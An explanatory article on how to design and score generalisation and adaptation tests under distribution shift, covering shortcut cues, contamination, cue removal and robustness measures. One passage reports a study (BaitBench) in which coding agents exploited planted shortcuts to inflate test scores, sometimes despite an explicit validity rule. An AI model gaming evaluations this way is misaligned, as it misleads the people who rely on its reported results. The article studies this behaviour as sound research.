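# Generalisation and adaptation tests for pretrained models under distribution shift: what they measure and how to design them

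## What the tests are and what they try to separate

Generalisation and adaptation tests measure how well a trained machine-learning model does a task after the experimenter changes some feature of the test, and then how much of any lost performance a little further training restores. Researchers run them on image classifiers, language models, coding agents and robot controllers, mostly to find out what a good score depends on.

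Developers now build most pretrained models in two stages. In pretraining, they train the model on a large and varied body of data, such as web text or captioned photographs. In fine-tuning, they continue the training on a smaller set of examples of one task. They then test the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers that other groups also use. The test items usually come from the same source as the fine-tuning examples but are kept out of training. A high score is therefore evidence only that the model does well on more data of the same kind. A difference between the training data and the test data is called a distribution shift. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) gives the example of a model that identifies tumours on tissue slides from one hospital but may do badly on slides from another.

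### Two classifiers with the same score

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also give a simple numerical example in which a model has to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. In its training data, 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. A cue is a feature of the input that a model uses to produce its answer. If the model uses the setting, that cue is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training data but is not part of the task.

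Suppose a dataset has as many cats as dogs, with 90% of the cats photographed indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. One classifier uses only the setting, labelling every indoor photograph "cat" and every outdoor one "dog". Another recognises the animal itself and is right 90% of the time in any setting. Both score 90% on a benchmark from the same source, so the benchmark can't distinguish them. On test photographs in which half of the cats and half of the dogs are indoors, the animal classifier still scores 90%, but the setting classifier drops to 50%, which is chance. If the test photographs reverse the original pattern, with 90% of the cats outdoors and 90% of the dogs indoors, the setting classifier drops to 10%.

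The half-and-half version is an example of cue removal, which means changing the test so that the cue is absent or no longer predicts the answer, while the task stays the same. The reversed version is harsher because the cue points to the wrong answer most of the time. Real networks seldom match either classifier exactly, and one trained on these photographs would probably rely partly on the setting.

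One reason a model might learn to rely on the setting is that this shortcut may be the simpler rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example using graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The intended rule is to check whether two points lie on the same loop, exactly half its length apart. In the training examples, checking only whether the two points are connected at all gives the same answers, so a learner that favours short rules may well learn that simpler check instead.

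Chance is another reason a model can do badly under shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the original kind. In systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, they changed details that don't affect the ordinary score, such as the random seed. The resulting models' scores diverged under shift, whereas a flaw in the data would have lowered them all. They contrast this with a skin lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had put around lesions they already thought cancerous. Using the ink raises the score on the original data, so training for the highest score has to produce a model that uses it.

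Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights can still differ by chance in how well they generalise. For each of several setups, *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports five fine-tuning runs that started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in how the data was batched. In the two setups that generalised best, most runs scored well on three changed test sets, but one of the five runs in one setup and two in the other did substantially worse on all three. It is unclear how common this is. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks with naturally occurring shifts, scores varied between runs by about 2.6 points under shift and 2.0 without it, excluding two datasets scored on a small subgroup. The spread may have been so small because WILDS supplies training data from several sources.

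*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot that receives an instruction and a camera image. Let *T* be the task the instruction specifies, *U* the visual information needed to do it, *Z* an irrelevant visual cue and *A* the action. In training, *T* and *Z* have mutual information above zero, so the cue helps predict the task. The robot should choose *A* from *T* and *U*, but a shortcut policy chooses it from *U* and *Z* and ignores the instruction. The changed test swaps the pairs, so that task 1 appears with cue 2 and task 2 with cue 1. It also measures how often the robot attempts the task the cue suggests, which distinguishes shortcut failures from other failures, such as fumbling the right object.

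### Ability, fit and recall

Shortcuts are only one way a score can mislead. A high score may partly reflect ability at the task, which is what most readers take it to measure. It may also reflect benchmark-specific fit, which is performance that depends on features of one benchmark and does not carry over to other versions of the task. If the test items were in the training data (contamination), the score may also reflect recall.

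Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, ran an experiment in which these differ. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark. Some duplicates were exact, and others posed the same problem in a different form. They then tested the model on that half, on the other half, and on a related benchmark. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to the model before this fine-tuning.

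| Fine-tuning data | Items seen | Items not seen | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), exact duplicates | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MBPP (short Python problems), exact duplicates | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, reworked duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

Exact duplicates of MBPP mostly improved scores on the items the model had trained on, which looks like recall. On MuSR, the gain extended fully to unseen items but not beyond the benchmark, which indicates fit, or what the paper calls "shallow generalization". Reworked MBPP problems also raised the score on another coding benchmark, so something broader than MBPP performance had improved. These results are less clear than the table suggests. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the benchmark related to MuSR, where guessing gives about 24%, and a model scoring near chance has little room to show a transferred gain or loss.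 Its training data also included reworked versions of every MBPP item before the experiment began. Most of the underlying scores have standard errors of two to four points.

Pretrained models can recall a large share of a benchmark's test items. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) let four pretrained models keep writing after answering a benchmark question. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out other test questions and their answers, none of which appeared in its input. It reproduced 96% of one coding benchmark this way and 80% of a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This scoring is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of the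 leaked items without recalling the answers.

Fit is harder to separate from ability. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain style with one that has seen 10,000. The second model may be able to answer the next question by doing little more than completing a familiar pattern. The paper calls this "task contamination" and treats exposure to the test items as the more severe case. In the narrower usage, contamination means only exposure to the test items, and heavy practice is a source of fit. But people also acquire abilities through practice. Whether a practised skill counts as ability depends on which other versions of the task it ought to cover, and the experimenter has to decide that before changing the test. Spiesberger and colleagues concede that shallow generalisation may be enough for much practical work if developers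 can bring every common task into the training data.

### Old inputs in new proportions, and new inputs

Changing the indoor and outdoor proportions gives the test more outdoor cats but no new kind of image, because outdoor cats already made up 10% of the cats in training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift in-support when every input in the changed test could reasonably have come from the original data. In their example of an out-of-support shift, the photographs still show cats and dogs but are taken at night instead of by day. If the training data had no night scenes, the model must extrapolate to new lighting.

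If a model fails when more of the cats are outdoors, this suggests that it relies too much on the setting, since it has already seen outdoor cats in training. A failure at night is harder to interpret. The model may have relied on a background that is now too dark to see, or it may have learned to recognise cats only in daylight. The type of shift also affects how much pretraining can be expected to help. In their experiments, it helped with out-of-support shifts but hardly at all with in-support ones.

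If every cat in training had been indoors, an outdoor cat would be a new kind of input, and so out-of-support. The crossed robot test is out-of-support for the same reason if training contained only matched pairs, even though each instruction and each cue appeared in training separately. Real-world datasets tend to mix in-support and out-of-support inputs. To separate them in one dataset, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary photographs from about 50,900 sketches of the same objects. Using the classifier, they estimated that only 162 of the sketches could have passed as part of the photograph collection.

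### Four measurements

A lower score on the changed test could mean that the model lacks the ability it needs, or that it has the ability but its training never required it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to distinguish the two, and most later designs resemble it. The experimenter needs an original dataset and a changed version, each with training items and separate test items. The experimenter trains the model on the original dataset and tests it on both versions, then gives it a small, fixed amount of further training on the changed version, called adaptation, and repeats both tests.

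The original score minus the changed score, both from before adaptation, is the performance gap. The share of it that adaptation removes is the gap closed:

gap closed = (changed score after − changed score before) ÷ (original score before − changed score before)

The setting classifier's gap on the half-and-half photographs is 90 − 50 = 40 points. If brief adaptation raises its score on those photographs from 50% to 82%, the adaptation has closed 32 of the 40 points, or 0.8 of the gap.

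The changed score before adaptation is the zero-shot score, even when the model was fine-tuned on the original task. Many papers instead use "zero-shot" for a pretrained model that has had no fine-tuning, and *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) notes that the definition varies from paper to paper. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (2024) uses "zero-shot generalization" for performance on a task the model never trained for, and "zero-shot transfer" for applying a model trained on one dataset to another without further training. The four-measurement design uses the transfer sense.

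Invented scores for the cat-and-dog task show the main patterns. The last row uses the reversed photographs and the others use the half-and-half set.

| Pattern | Original, before | Changed, before | Original, after | Changed, after | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drop | 90 | 89 | 90 | 90 | The model does not depend on the cue |
| Drop, then repair | 90 | 50 | 89 | 88 | The original training data lacked variety |
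| Drop that persists | 90 | 50 | 90 | 53 | The model cannot do the task without the cue |
| Repair that damages the original score | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | The two versions pull the model in opposite directions |

Liu and colleagues defined three outcomes, which correspond to the last three rows. Every one of these readings can be wrong.

A model whose score doesn't drop on a changed test may still rely on a shortcut if the changed test contains that shortcut too. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, ranked question-answering models by how little they relied on known shortcuts, such as picking an answer close to words from the question, and then by their scores on other datasets used to test generalisation. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, one of these datasets agreed with the shortcut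 ranking at 0.09 and another at 0.25, while the ordinary test, from the same source as the training data, agreed at 0.70. Some of the datasets meant to be harder taught models the same shortcuts, and more strongly.

When adaptation removes a drop in score, the model may have learned the task during adaptation or picked up a new shortcut peculiar to the changed items. In either case, the good score after adaptation is weak evidence of what the model could do before. When the drop persists, the adaptation may have been too short, or the changed test may contain mislabelled or unanswerable items that more training would not fix.

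A drop in the original score is the most ambiguous pattern. In the last row, the classifier has learned to associate indoor scenes with dogs. It has replaced one shortcut with its opposite and still has not learned to recognise the animals, though its gap closed is a perfect 1. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found, in small language models trained on copies of a mathematics benchmark, that later fine-tuning can lower the test score by overwriting memorised test problems. A language model's original score can therefore fall after adaptation even when its ability is unchanged.

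## Choosing the cue and removing it without changing the task

The four scores are informative only if the experimenter removes a feature that the model was using and that the task does not need. If the model never used the background, changing it does not lower the score, though the model may still rely on another shortcut. If the task needs the feature, removing it makes the task harder for any model, so a lower score is little evidence of a shortcut.

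### Measuring reliance on a cue

The cheapest measure compares the model's accuracy on items that contain the suspected cue with its accuracy on items that don't. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, write it as

δ(D, s) = accuracy on items in D with s − accuracy on items in D without s

where D is the dataset and s is the cue. They computed it for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match photographs with captions, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. On photographs of baby pacifiers, one version of CLIP was more than 60 points less accurate when no baby was in the picture, and it most often took the pacifier for a water bottle. On can openers it was 45 points less accurate when there was no can.

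These are correlations across natural photographs, and a pacifier photographed without a baby may differ in other ways, such as being smaller or still in its packet. Yang and colleagues add that accuracy falls when a feature that belongs to the class, such as a taxi's yellow colour, is missing, so a person has to judge which features are shortcuts. Experimenters also can't assume that a well-known shortcut affects every model. Classifiers trained on a popular set of celebrity portraits tend to do badly on blond men, who are rare in that set, but CLIP's accuracy did not fall for them.

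Matched pairs deal with the first problem. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, make a copy of each image with the cue removed and everything else kept as far as possible, and run the same classifier on both. Their measure is

Δ = z(original image) − z(image without the cue)

where z is the raw score that the network gives to the class it predicted for the original. It picks up partial reliance, since the score can fall a long way before the predicted label changes. But it is only as good as the editing. Wang and Lu discard pairs in which the cue is still there, other content has changed, or the edit has left conspicuous marks.

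The opposite approach is to show the cue without the object. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a cue harmful if it is enough by itself to make a classifier predict the class. Several ImageNet classifiers label a bird feeder "hummingbird" when no hummingbird is present, even if a bee is sitting on the feeder and "bee" is one of the available answers. To measure this, the researchers built Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 real photographs for each of 100 cues. They included a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the cue and not the class, and at least two of four classifiers still predicted the class.

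They score a classifier by how well its predicted probability for a class separates these photographs from ordinary test photographs of that class. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a random hummingbird photograph gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a random feeder photograph, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Networks trained only on ImageNet had average scores of 0.63 to 0.88 over the 100 cues, and networks pretrained on larger collections and then fine-tuned on ImageNet had average scores of 0.88 to 0.92. Only photographs that fooled two classifiers were included, so the scores don't show how often a random feeder photograph would fool one. The network that scored 0.63 was also used to find the photographs, which should lower its score, but a similar network that wasn't used in the search scored 0.65.

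Training on partial inputs instead shows whether the cue carries enough information to be worth using. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and trained networks on the backgrounds alone. These networks labelled 40% to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The backgrounds are therefore informative, but a network trained on whole photographs may still make little use of them. Given only backgrounds, a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) trained on whole photographs from the nine classes scored 43.6%, while one trained on all of ImageNet scored 17.8%.

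Partial inputs can also contain more information than the experimenter intended. A network trained only on cut-out objects against black still scored about 23% on the background images, probably because the size of the patch covering the object revealed the object's size.

### Natural and planted cues

All of these cues occurred naturally in the data. Natural cues are the ones that matter when a model is used, but people have to find them and can't be sure they have found them all. For Spurious ImageNet, one person spent about 13 hours looking through candidate features for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the list, it contained 322 cues in 233 classes.

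An experimenter who plants the cue knows what it is and which test items lack it. In Waterbirds, a widely used image set, the background cue is partly planted. Each image is a real bird pasted onto a real background. The birds and backgrounds were paired so that the training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land, and 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) goes further and plants shortcuts that the system under test is free to ignore. The researchers gave prediction problems to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. Each agent got a training set and a public test set, and could score its program on the public set as often as it liked. The researchers also scored the final program on held-out data that the agent never saw. Each of the three problems contains a shortcut that works on the public set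 and is absent from the held-out set.

In the first problem, groups of rows share a source, such as one user or device, and the answer is

y = βᵀx + b + noise

where x is the row's 50 numerical features, β is a fixed set of weights and b is an offset peculiar to the source. An honest program can learn β. It can't work out b from the features, but an agent can look b up by averaging the training answers from the same source. The held-out rows come from new sources, so the lookup fails there. In the second problem, the public test rows have near-copies in the training set with identical answers. The third has no signal at all, because the labels are coin flips, and any lasting score above 50% has to come from fitting the public labels.

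In half of the runs, the base condition, agents were asked only for the best score. The other half added a validity rule that warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources. The seven agents included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two language models acting as judges classed 60.2% of the base runs and 54.0% of the runs with the rule as exploiting a shortcut. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the difference, with its rate falling from 62.2% to 37.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Across both conditions, the judges found exploitation in 82.5% of runs on the shared-source problem, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips.

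Some of the base runs counted here may not have been mistakes. An analyst whose future data will come from the same users would be right to use the lookup, and the base prompt leaves open where future data will come from. The second condition removes this ambiguity but lowered the rate by only about six points, so ambiguity can't explain much of the behaviour. The planted design also provides a check on the judges. In the two problems with numerical answers, the typical prediction error was larger on the held-out data by a median of 1.005 in runs judged exploitative, against 0.012 in the others. This check is weaker than it looks, because the judges could see those scores.

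BaitBench measures what an agent does when a shortcut is available. It can't show how often shortcuts occur in real data, and the only evidence on that still comes from natural cues.

### Five ways to remove a cue

**Deletion** in text can be as simple as leaving a hint out of a prompt. In a photograph, something has to fill the space where the cue was, usually a block of black or grey. That makes the shift out-of-support, since the training photographs had no such blocks. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that cutting along an object's outline leaves its shape visible, while covering it with a rectangle also hides much of the scene.

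**Randomisation** keeps the cue in the test but stops it from predicting the answer, as in the half-and-half cat and dog photographs. An experimenter can do this by selecting from existing photographs, which leaves the images unedited. The shift is then in-support if the training data included some of the rarer combinations. But this gives a small test. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds go against the pattern, and a natural dataset with the same imbalance would offer few items to choose from. Xiao and colleagues got a larger test by cutting out each object and pasting it onto a background from a random class. Because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, they also pasted objects onto other backgrounds from the same class. Comparing the two pasted versions separates the effect of the background from the effect of the editing.

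| Test images | ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object pasted onto another background of the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object pasted onto a background of a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

The two networks lose almost the same amount between the first row and the last, 19.9 and 20.7 points. The network trained on all of ImageNet loses 13.9 of those points when the background still matches the class, so only 6.0 are due to a misleading background. The other network loses 6.4 points with a matching background and a further 14.3 with a misleading one. Without the middle row, an experimenter would have concluded that the two rely on backgrounds equally.

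**Reversal.** Xiao and colleagues also paired every object with a background from the next class in their list, so that the background is always associated with a wrong class. This test is sensitive, but it is a poor choice if the model will adapt afterwards, because the model can learn the opposite shortcut, as with the reversed cat and dog photographs. Randomised backgrounds offer no such shortcut. The more reliable the original shortcut was, the fewer reversed pairs the training data will contain. If it contains none, the shift is out-of-support.

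In **replacement**, the experimenter puts something else where the cue was. For their background-only images, Xiao and colleagues covered each object with a repeated strip of its surroundings. They decided against using a neural network that fills gaps realistically, because it might have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect, which would have restored the object class they had removed. A good replacement keeps the image closer to natural images than a black block does, but how close depends on what fills the gap, and the filling may itself be a cue.

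Some researchers replace the cue inside the network, by overwriting the internal values at its location with values from a copy of the image that lacks the cue. Wang and Lu found that this works only in the earlier layers. Beyond a point typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network, information from the cue had spread to other locations, so overwriting the original one no longer undid the cue's effect. Changing the input is therefore a safer way to test whether a model relies on the cue.

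**Altering the training sample.** *INCONVENIENT* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) distorts the training data and leaves the test set unchanged. It uses 200 tabular datasets, each split into a training pool and a test set. A linear model fitted to the pool gives each feature a coefficient, which measures how strongly and in which direction the feature predicts the answer. The researchers choose a coefficient and rank the training rows by how far each would push it in the direction they want. They add rows in that order until a linear model fitted to the selection has a coefficient that is, for example, twice its usual size, less than 40% of it, or opposite in sign. The model under test trains on that selection, while the test set remains a fair sample of the original population.

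Nobody edits the test items, so their labels stay valid and there are no editing artefacts. Every row comes from the same population, so the shift is in-support as long as the selection keeps some rows of every kind. However, selecting the training rows also changed coefficients that the researchers were not targeting. The median change was more than 100% of the original size in the classification datasets and between 26% and 61% in the datasets with numerical answers. A lower score therefore can't be attributed to the chosen feature alone. The selection is also smaller than the pool on which the comparison model trains, so part of any drop in score may come from having fewer examples.

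Training on the selections lowered the models' AUC by 0.18 to 0.24 on average in classification. On problems with numerical answers, it lowered R², the share of the variation in the answers that a model predicts, by 0.35 to 0.45. These averages overstate the danger of biased samples in general, because the researchers dropped every selection that lowered a model's score by less than 0.1. The method also requires training a new model for each selection, so it tests a way of training, which can start from any pretrained model, and can't be applied to a finished model as it stands.

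### Unnatural inputs, and remove-and-retrain

Deleting a cue can change a model's predictions for reasons unrelated to the cue. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. The predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because a grid of black squares resembles these objects. Once a quarter of an image was black, most predictions had little to do with its content. This happened even when the least relevant patches were removed first, so the loss of useful information can't have been the main cause.

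Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, cut a photograph into patches and process them as a set, so an experimenter can leave a patch out without putting anything in its place. When Jain and colleagues did this, the network mostly kept its original answer or moved to a related class. Deletion is therefore a fairer test for these networks, but it complicates comparisons between a transformer and an older network because the two are no longer given the same test.

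Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with the problem by letting a network get used to the edit. They wanted to evaluate methods that estimate which pixels matter to a classifier. Their procedure, remove-and-retrain, has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, in both sets.
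3. Train new networks from scratch on the edited training images, five for each setting.
4. Test them on the edited test images, and compare the drop with the drop from removing pixels at random.

The random comparison shows how much retraining matters. A ResNet-50 that scored 76.7% on clean ImageNet photographs scored 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. Networks retrained on images altered in the same way scored 63.5%. Most of the first drop therefore occurred because the original network had not been trained on such images, and most of the information needed for the task was still there.

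But retraining produces a different network, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. If the retrained network does well, the edited images still contain enough information for the task, but this doesn't show whether the original network used the removed pixels. Redundancy makes this problem worse. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them have been removed, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph share much of their information.

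The removed region can also reveal the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Blacking out the object leaves a black patch in the same place, and a retrained network can use the patch to get the answer. They found the same problem in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network given only the outlines of the removed regions reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% when given the full images.

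In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) found that informative pixels can also survive removal because many methods give a pixel a negative score when it counts as evidence for a different class. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves these in place, and they can be informative enough for a retrained network to do well. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another persistent bias, related to how blurry the importance estimates are.

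Two methods partly fix these problems. Rong and colleagues fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removed region much harder to detect. With average-colour filling, the rankings of importance methods with and without retraining were only weakly correlated (0.15, where 1 is full agreement). With the new filling, the correlation was 0.84, so retraining was hardly needed to rank the methods. Cai and colleagues propose keeping the most important pixels instead of removing them, and briefly fine-tuning the original network instead of training a new one. One version adjusts only the final layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes. This is similar to brief adaptation and shares its advantage of staying close to the model being studied.

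The safest way to remove a cue is with edits whose size, shape and position are unrelated to the answer. Where that is impossible, the experimenter can train a network on only the outlines of the edits, as Rong and colleagues did, to measure how well they predict the answer.

### Checking that the task survived

A changed test can be unfair in ways the model's score doesn't show. The most basic check is whether people can still do the task. Xiao and colleagues checked their edited test images by hand and removed those in which the cutting program had missed the object or kept much of the old background. This catches gross failures, but a checker who knows the intended answer tends to see it. A better check is to have people label the changed items without having seen the originals, and to compare their accuracy on the two versions.

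The labels may also need correcting. After covering the marked object in each background-only image, Xiao and colleagues found that some images still showed the class, for example because the original marking covered only one of two dogs. Such images do not test the cue alone. The two-person rule for Spurious ImageNet guards against the same mistake.

An oracle model, trained on plentiful data from the changed version, shows whether the task is still learnable. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. On new images of that kind, it scored 17.3 points higher than a network trained on the original images, which means that much of the second network's drop in accuracy was avoidable. But an oracle can also succeed by using a new shortcut, as the networks that predicted the label from black patches did, so it needs a cue-only test too. Given only backgrounds,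 the network trained on random backgrounds scored 15%, barely above chance. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets that kept the correct object but changed the background.

The last check is to make an equally large edit to something irrelevant. It should do little harm, and whatever harm it does sets the baseline:

effect of the cue = score after the irrelevant edit − score after removing the cue

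The same-class backgrounds in the table above serve this purpose, and so does random pixel removal in remove-and-retrain. The irrelevant edit has to match the cue-removing edit in kind as well as size, since a few large black blocks and many scattered grey pixels disturb a network differently. If the irrelevant edit lowers performance nearly as much as removing the cue, as it did for the blacked-out patches, the experimenter needs a better edit before drawing any conclusion about the model.

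### Why ignoring a cue is not competence

A valid test can still give a good score to a model that ignores the cue but is bad at the task. In Yang and colleagues' results on Waterbirds, one version of CLIP recognised 91.6% of waterbirds on water and 59.0% of those on land, a difference of 32.6 points. A larger version recognised only 55.6% on water and 34.0% on land, a difference of 21.7 points. It called most landbirds landbirds on either background, so it seems to have favoured that answer in general. Judged by the difference alone, the larger version depends less on the background, but it is much worse at finding waterbirds. Similarly, a robot policy that ignores its instructions would pass any test that only rewords them.

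*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October 2026) shows how training can produce this kind of insensitivity. Gupta, Zhang and Jin gave two small language models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as "I believe the answer is B". They applied four versions of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond in the same way with and without the hint. The versions differ in what has to stay the same: the model's written answer, its internal activity, its attention pattern, or how often it gives the suggested answer.

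All four versions of the training made the models follow wrong hints less often, which is the usual measure of success. The researchers then took questions that a model got wrong without a hint and added a hint naming either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, and the two rates fell by almost the same amount (the drop for right hints minus the drop for wrong ones was between −0.02 and +0.07). The training rewards this behaviour because a model can satisfy every version by ignoring the hint, and 80% of the hints in the training questions were wrong.

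How bad this is depends on the intended task. These hints come with no supporting evidence, and a model that can't already answer the question can check them only by working through it again, so ignoring them all may be reasonable. But a test with only wrong hints can't distinguish a model that evaluates a hint and rejects it from one that now ignores all hints. That difference matters in many real tasks, for example when the hint is a user's correction of the model's mistake.

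The insensitivity was also narrow. In training, the hint always came before the question. The researchers compared hints in different positions that the original Llama model had followed about equally often. The version of the training that works on internal activity reduced how often the model followed wrong hints by 82% when they came before the answer options, and by 17% when they came after. The trained model also still used the parts of the network that had carried hints to the answer. Resetting those parts to their values without a hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors that hints had caused, while resetting other, randomly chosen parts corrected at most 12%.

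One of the Gemma results resembles the waterbird case. The version of the training that matches how often the model gives the suggested answer seemed especially good at making it resist unfamiliar kinds of hint, but the resulting model also answered D to 54% of questions that had no hint. A model that usually answers D will seldom follow a hint towards A, B or C. When the researchers adjusted the original model's answers to give it a similar preference for D, most of the apparent advantage over the version trained on written answers disappeared. The performance gap has the same weakness, because a model that always gives the same answer has no gap on any balanced test.

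## Scoring the model before it adapts, and what pretraining contributes

The zero-shot score is the model's score on a valid changed test before any further training. Whether a score of 76% is good depends on the model's score on the original test and on how hard the changed items are for models in general. Researchers account for these two factors in several ways, and the choice of method can reverse the ranking of two models.

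### Measuring the drop

The simplest measure is the performance gap, or raw drop, between the original test and the changed one. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares a model that scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the changed one with a model that scores 90% and 76%. The first model loses 5 points and the second loses 14. Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust, but the second is still the better choice for classifying the changed images because it scores a point higher on them.

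A raw drop also depends on where the model started, since a model that scores 30% can't lose 40 points. The relative drop adjusts for this:

relative drop = (original score − changed score) ÷ original score

For the two models it comes to 6.3% and 15.6%. But it treats a score of zero as the bottom of the scale, and on most tests a guesser does better than that. The setting classifier in the cat-and-dog example fell from 90% to 50%, a relative drop of 44%, when it had in fact lost everything. Subtracting the score that guessing would earn gives the right answer, 100%:

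chance-corrected drop = (original score − changed score) ÷ (original score − chance)

Correcting for chance matters a lot on tests with two or four answers but makes almost no difference on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The corrected loss is unstable for weak models, because a model that drops from 52% to 51% on a two-way test has lost half its above-chance accuracy, quite possibly through noise. The corrected loss can also exceed 100%, as when the reversed photographs push the setting classifier down to 10%, which is below chance.

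### Comparing with an oracle model

Unlike the measures above, an oracle model shows, at least roughly, whether a better score was possible on the changed test. The shortfall is the oracle's score on the changed test minus the zero-shot score. For example, Xiao and colleagues' two networks differed by 17.3 points on random backgrounds. The shortfall doesn't depend on the original score, so a model that was always bad at the task also has a large shortfall.

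Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, score language models this way in an evaluation they call LENS. Open-ended answers have no simple accuracy measure, so they compare each model with its oracle directly. Their data are 479,000 English requests sent to OpenAI's models, with the responses. They made 192 splits in which the training and test requests came from different months, places or groups of users. They grouped users by how early they had started using the service and how many requests they sent per day.

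They fine-tuned three pretrained models on each of 27 training sets, for 81 models in total. For each split, they also fine-tuned an oracle from the same pretrained model on the same amount of data, but taken from the same month range, user group or place as the test. The model and its oracle both answered 100 test requests, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

| What differs between training and test | Splits | Comparisons lost to the oracle | Comparisons won |
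|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 64 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 88% | 2% |
| Location | 72 | 88% | 1% |

Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as an average loss of 73%, meaning the share of comparisons that the models lost, averaged over the three kinds of split. This figure doesn't measure a fall in accuracy or how much better the oracle's answers were. A judge could produce 88% either by consistently preferring some small difference in style or by seeing serious mistakes.

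The size of the shift also doesn't easily explain the differences between the rows. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of requests look the same, random samples scored 0.96, user groups 0.61, months 0.54 and locations 0.05. Requests from different user groups were therefore slightly more alike than requests from different months, yet the models lost twice as often in the user-group tests. This may be partly because the oracle for a given month trained on requests from all months up to that one, including the months its competitor had trained on, whereas the oracle for a user group trained only on that group. A useful baseline for such tests is a comparison between two oracles trained on separate samples of the same requests, which should perform about equally well.

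### Accuracy on the line

Training an oracle takes a lot of compute, and there is often too little data from the changed distribution to do it. The alternative is to compare the model's score on the changed test with the scores of other models that did equally well on the original test. This works because, under many shifts, a model's score on the original test predicts its score on the changed test well.

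Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on the original data. On several shifts the points fell along a line. The line had an R² of 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, and 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years. Training for longer, using more data from the same source or changing the size of the network moved a model along the line but not off it.

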